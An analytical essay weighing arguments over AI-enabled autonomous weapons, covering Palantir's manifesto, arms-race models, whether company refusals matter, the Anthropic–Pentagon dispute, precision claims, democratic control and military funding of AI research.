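In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point manifesto based on a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. The company assumes that AI weapons will be built and asks "who will build them and for what purpose", as DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports. It argues that America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates", according to the extracts in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*. Karp and Zamiska expect AI to replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence (persuading enemies that an attack would fail or do them more harm than good). If they are right, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to build weapons becomes easier to attack.

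Kathleen Hicks defended Replicator as a deterrent, saying she wanted China's leaders to consider the risks of aggression every morning and conclude that "today is not the day". Fair Observer's *Automated Warfare Is Risky and Really Motivated by Wealth* (2024), which quotes her, argues that the industry's main motive is money and lists earlier "miracle weapons" that disappointed, from the electronic battlefield in Vietnam to Ronald Reagan's missile shield.

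Palantir would profit if governments accepted its argument, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Even some opponents of these weapons accept part of it. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) would prefer a ban. But they concede that if an aggressive power developed fully autonomous forces that nothing else, including nuclear deterrence, could stop, other countries might have to build their own. They consider this far from certain.

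Karp's case depends mostly on the premise that rivals will build the same weapons whatever the United States does. The usual reply is that rivals build them partly because of American weapons. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they arm too, and everyone may end up with more weapons without being any safer.

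A race could also make the competitors careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams racing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, and failure is a disaster for everyone.

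A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between the two teams. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose firm A has a capability of 0.9, firm B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.6. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. B can win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.5, which gives it an expected value of about 0.5. Letting A win would be worth only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to B, so B cuts its safety level, and A has to respond.

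If A goes down to 0.5, B would have to cut to just under 0.2 to win. That is worth about 0.2 to B, and so is letting A win (0.5 × 0.4), so B has no reason to go further. A wins the race with a 50 percent chance of disaster. In general, when the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1:

| A's lead over B | Enmity | A's safety level | Chance of disaster |
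|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 percent |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 83 percent |

Both sides can use this result. Karp could argue that a big lead lets the leader be careful, which is a reason to give the military the best suppliers. His critics could argue that rivals will try to close the gap, and that manifestos about adversaries increase enmity.

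In most versions of the model, disaster becomes more likely with more competitors and, surprisingly, with better information. For two firms with enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 50 percent if neither firm knows anyone's capability, even its own, and 67 percent if both firms know both capabilities. With five firms, these figures rise to 80 and 83 percent.

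The model fits frontier labs better than drone makers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts all competitors equally. A drone that hits a school harms the people inside, but not the maker's competitors. A company that finishes second can also still sell plenty of drones.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing also gives safety researchers at the labs less time to study systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

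Some military evidence suggests that hurry leads to skipped tests. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey aircraft in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so militaries can evidently skip tests without an arms race.

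Scharre doesn't think that countries are in an AI arms race. By one standard academic definition, military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal 4 or 5 percent. In 2021 he cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that AI research and development took about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's 2020 budget. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, recorded in October 2025, he said that AI was "not even a priority" at about 1 percent of the budget.

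He thinks the winner will be whichever military works out how to use AI, as armies once had to do with the tank. He expects the American and Chinese militaries to have access to roughly the same AI. In his view, a lead of six to twelve months for American labs "means nothing" if the US military is five or ten years behind the frontier in using the technology.

His spending figure now looks out of date. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group requested up to $54.6 billion for 2027, which is 3.6 percent of the Department of War's total request of $1.5 trillion. Adding the $46 billion for AI computing raises the share to 6.7 percent. The total request was 42 percent above current funding, well past the threshold for an arms race.

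But the Senate's bill offers much less, with $6.2 billion of its $1.1 trillion, or about 0.6 percent, going to drones and counter-drone systems. These figures don't cover the same things as Bloomberg's, and American spending alone can't prove that two countries are in a race. Still, Scharre's conclusion matches what Congress seems willing to pay for much more closely than it matches what the Pentagon wants.

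If Scharre is right about adoption, Karp's argument is weaker, because the Pentagon's main problem isn't a shortage of talented suppliers. Steckler blames entrenched culture, slow procedures and a degraded industrial base, and notes that mass-producing autonomous drones would require non-Chinese parts that don't yet exist. He also warns that it might be too late to fix these problems once a major war starts. That is a reason to prepare early, but it supports investing in factories and training at least as much as in better AI.

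The deterrence argument would be seriously weakened if China slowed its own programmes in response to American restraint that it could verify, and would look much stronger if China sped up regardless. Nobody has tested this, since the United States hasn't held back. Scharre says the Chinese officers he talks to are sceptical of AI and want people to supervise it, but he worries that their military may take more risks because it feels behind. Similarly, the trailing firm in the model is the first to cut safety.

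### If another company would supply them anyway

An engineer who dislikes these weapons may still decide that refusing is pointless. Google left Maven and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Palantir took it on.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from opponents of autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the engineering talent needed to build them "is not scarce or restricted". Neither is the computing power. Shield AI listed a chip for its V-Bat drone that performs 100 trillion operations per second, far below the American export limit at the time of 4,800 trillion. If governments can't keep the talent and chips off the market, one company can't do it by refusing to build the weapons.

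However, "someone else will do it" combines several claims: that there will be a substitute, that it will arrive immediately, that it will work as well, and that the seller will accept the same terms. If *p* is the chance that nobody else supplies the system, *d* the share of its useful life lost to delay, and *q* the share of its performance lost by using the substitute, then:

*share of the capability removed by refusing = p + (1 − p) × [d + (1 − d) × q]*

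For example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that no other supplier would build a substitute, and that any substitute would arrive six months late in a useful life of five years and perform 5 percent worse. Refusing would then remove 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05), or about 19 percent, of what the system would have done. That is a substantial effect even though a substitute was likely. Someone who thinks the system would save lives should count this loss as a reason against refusing.

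When a company refuses to supply a weapon, the terms of use have to be considered separately from the weapon's capability, because a new supplier may insist on more limits or fewer. If it insists on fewer, the refusal can leave the military with slightly less capability and much more freedom to use it.

| | Google and Maven | Anthropic and the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no substitute | Close to zero, since other companies wanted the work | None, since OpenAI signed within hours |
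| Delay | Unclear, though the software reached more than 60 sites in 2018 | Over six months to move 90 percent of classified work, but the Pentagon could use Claude meanwhile |
| Quality lost | Probably little at first, since Google's algorithms stayed in use | Perhaps none, if users really preferred newer rival models |
| Terms changed | Palantir, a much more willing supplier, gained most | OpenAI accepted weaker limits, and new federal policy discourages suppliers from setting any |

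Neither refusal seems to have deprived the Pentagon of much. Google's refusal mainly affected its own policy, and it kept a written weapons pledge for almost seven years. Anthropic's may even have led to weaker limits, at least in the short run. Its public stand could still lead Congress to pass stricter rules, but it would be hard to separate that effect from the effect of the labs' other warnings about AI.

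A company's refusal matters more if other companies might refuse too. If any of four labs could supply a system, one lab's refusal blocks it only when the other three also refuse. The chance of that is 12.5 percent if each of the three independently has a 50 percent chance of refusing, but only 0.1 percent if each has a 10 percent chance. This helps explain why some employees at OpenAI and Google supported a competitor in court, since a norm shared by several labs could block a system when one lab's policy could not.

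The effect of a company's refusal also depends on what it withholds. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect military data, more than algorithms or chips, to limit how well these weapons work. If so, refusal by a company with years of combat video could have more effect than refusal by a lab whose general-purpose model has several close rivals.

The replacement argument depends on the assumption that the substitute is nearly as good. Comparing Claude with the models that replaced it on the same military tasks, and noting when each became available, would test that assumption in Anthropic's case. Most of the public evidence comes from Emil Michael, who is not a neutral source.

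### Whether the weapons would spare lives

Some supporters say that autonomous weapons would make war less deadly. The US government argued in its 2018 paper on automated targeting that this would be true for civilians, and Hicks said Replicator's systems would "put fewer people in the line of fire". Machines don't get tired, frightened or angry as soldiers do, and they can take longer to check a target because nobody dies if the enemy shoots them first.

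In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for keeping human judgment, and begins with a 27-hour firefight that his Ranger platoon fought in Afghanistan in 2009. But as his title suggests, people also make terrible mistakes about whom to shoot, so autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers rather than perfect ones.

Software makes different mistakes than people do, though, and every copy makes the same ones. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Commanders who have learned to trust the software may not notice the errors.

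Software that makes fewer targeting mistakes than soldiers in tests could make more in war if the tests cover only familiar terrain. In a hypothetical example, soldiers choose the wrong target in 2 percent of strikes, or 20 times in 1,000. Software that is wrong in 1 percent of strikes in familiar terrain would make half as many mistakes as the soldiers in tests held there. But if it is wrong in 30 percent of strikes elsewhere, and a tenth of its strikes happen elsewhere, it would make 9 + 30 = 39 mistakes in 1,000 strikes. It would make fewer mistakes than the soldiers only if no more than about 3 percent of its strikes took place in unfamiliar terrain.

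A person may also notice that a situation makes no sense. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, recounts how a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he didn't report an attack. But one good decision doesn't show how often people catch such errors.

A more accurate weapon can still kill more civilians if armies use it more often. Steckler finds that AI has greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran. If AI halved the share of strikes that hit the wrong target but tripled the number of strikes, the number of mistaken strikes would rise by half.

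Even if autonomous weapons don't increase civilian casualties in any given war, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect them to do harm, because leaders who risk fewer of their own soldiers face fewer political consequences for starting a war. If each war killed 40 percent fewer people but wars became more than two-thirds more common, total deaths would still rise.

This is plausible, but there is little evidence about how large the effect is. Scharre sees arguments both ways. Countries may find it harder to judge who would win when so much depends on software they can't inspect, and that makes miscalculation more likely. But better surveillance makes a surprise attack harder to prepare. In Ukraine, drones seem to have made the front line more static, because each side can see the other gathering its forces.

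Scharre is more worried about speed. Trading algorithms have caused "flash crashes" in financial markets, where regulators can halt trading. He fears that autonomous forces could fight a "flash war" that nobody could halt in the same way. A small mistake in such a war could kill far more people than years of more accurate strikes had saved.

The data that could settle the question of precision are mostly secret or don't exist. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, at least 14 loitering munitions appear, from their specifications, able to pursue individual people autonomously, but governments and manufacturers are vague about whether anyone has used such modes. The same researchers wrote in 2024 that weapons in Ukraine had already killed without a person directly involved at the moment of firing, but as late as December 2025 The New York Times knew of no drone there that automated every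 step. Without agreement on whether autonomous attacks have happened, outsiders can't calculate how often they go wrong.

The argument that autonomous weapons would reduce harm by being more precise assumes that their test results will hold up in war and that armies won't respond by fighting more. Comparing records of wrongful strikes with and without human target selection, in similar conditions, would test the first assumption. If the autonomous weapons did clearly better, including in places their makers hadn't planned for, opponents would have to base their case on the danger that wars would become more frequent or faster.

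### Who should set the limits

Thayer and other supporters of the Pentagon say that a supplier shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected Dario Amodei. If several labs could each veto a lawful operation, they would control part of the country's defence policy without answering to the public.

The argument from democratic authority is strong against a supplier that can stop an operation by technical means, but weak against one that declines to sell. Anthropic was between the two, since it wanted written limits but apparently had no technical way to stop an operation. Democratic authority gives the government good grounds for ending such a contract, but the government needs a further justification, such as a real threat to security, to punish the company as well.

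Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two former Pentagon officials, blame the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon partly on the two sides' different definitions of autonomous weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, they add that it isn't clear what a large language model like Claude would contribute to such a weapon, which usually needs small, specialised software. If they are right, the Pentagon had little practical reason to want the use that Anthropic refused, and both sides risked a great deal over a principle.

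Anthropic's best reply is that the law may be years behind the technology. International negotiators have only recently agreed on how to characterise autonomous weapons, and have not yet agreed on a definition. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* calls for limits in the 2027 defence bill. Such limits would satisfy the demand that elected lawmakers decide, though legislators can also regulate too much. Horowitz and Kahn complain that the Senate's draft has dozens of pages of "micro-level regulation", and think misunderstandings about AI and weapons are already affecting policy.

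Elected governments also don't always follow public opinion. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an Ipsos survey from 2020 and 2021 in which about 61 percent of adults across 28 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons. India was the only country where a majority supported them. The survey is old, and people might answer differently after watching the war in Ukraine, but it weakens the claim that these weapons have the public's consent.

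Simmons-Edler and colleagues see a deeper danger, that replacing soldiers with machines could help a tyrant overthrow representative government. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, a check that is lost when drones replace them. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) treats Anthropic's demand for a person in the kill chain as a partial remedy. Critics of Anthropic could answer that a contract offers little protection against a government willing to break the law.

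Companies that favour military AI also try to influence policy. In its manifesto, Palantir suggests that the United States should reconsider its all-volunteer army and calls for undoing the "postwar neutering of Germany and Japan". Schwarz describes how venture investors lobbied the Pentagon to change its purchasing practices. Public argument and lobbying differ from a binding contract term, but anyone who worries about unelected executives shaping defence policy should worry about these as well.

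The government's position assumes that elected institutions supervise how the military uses AI. Proof that the Pentagon had used AI in ways Congress didn't know about would badly damage that position. Anthropic's position would be much weaker if Congress passed specific limits and the Pentagon released enough information for outsiders to check that it followed them.

### What military money does to AI research

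Karp and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley owes a debt to the state, whose partnership with industry funded the research behind rockets, satellites and pharmaceuticals. Military money might also fund research that makes AI more reliable. Scharre notes that armed forces often insist on equipment that survives worse conditions than commercial products do, even if it is heavier or harder to use. In 2017, the Pentagon's JASON advisory group called unreliable neural networks "a potential roadblock" to military use, so the Pentagon has a good reason to pay for more reliable ones.

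Armies also tolerate accidents that few civilian customers would accept. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. An army used to such losses may consider a fairly unreliable drone good enough.

In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that a university laboratory that accepts classified funding might no longer be able to publish freely or work with foreign colleagues. Researchers who never chose military work might see their programmes absorbed into it. Governments that regard AI as a weapons technology could restrict researchers' travel and publications, as they did with nuclear scientists.

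The United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen early in the Cold War, and he became the father of China's rocket programme. His case is a warning that secrecy and expulsions can harm science without keeping the technology from a rival. The software behind autonomous weapons is even harder to contain than rocket designs were, because so much of it is already public.

The danger is real, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues say more about what could happen than about what has happened, and some of the restrictions they cite have little to do with autonomous weapons. For example, the American limits on chip exports apply only to chips far more powerful than the one in the V-Bat drone. Governments would probably guard frontier AI even if nobody built another armed drone, because they also have hacking and economic competition to worry about.

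The benefits may not spread far either. Horowitz and Kahn say that the debates over autonomous weapons and frontier AI safety "are about different problems". A method for detecting when a drone's cameras show unfamiliar terrain might also help a driverless car, but it wouldn't reveal whether a general-purpose model was deceiving its users. If weapons continue to use small, specialised models, paying to make them reliable will do little for the safety research that frontier labs need.

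Simmons-Edler and colleagues want universities to treat military funding like money from industry, with ethics training, oversight and clear rules about which projects are acceptable. They don't want universities to give up this funding, and they accept that much of it does no harm to academic freedom. These measures would cost little, although a university that depends on a large grant may not examine it very strictly.

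Both sides' claims depend on how open the funded research is. Military money could improve civilian AI if researchers publish their methods, but a classified reliability test helps only the people cleared to read it. One could compare how many publications, foreign co-authors, and methods used in civilian products AI laboratories have before and after their first large military grant. If those numbers held steady, Simmons-Edler and colleagues would have less reason to worry. If they fell sharply compared with those of similar laboratories without such grants, it would be hard to argue that the money benefits AI safety.
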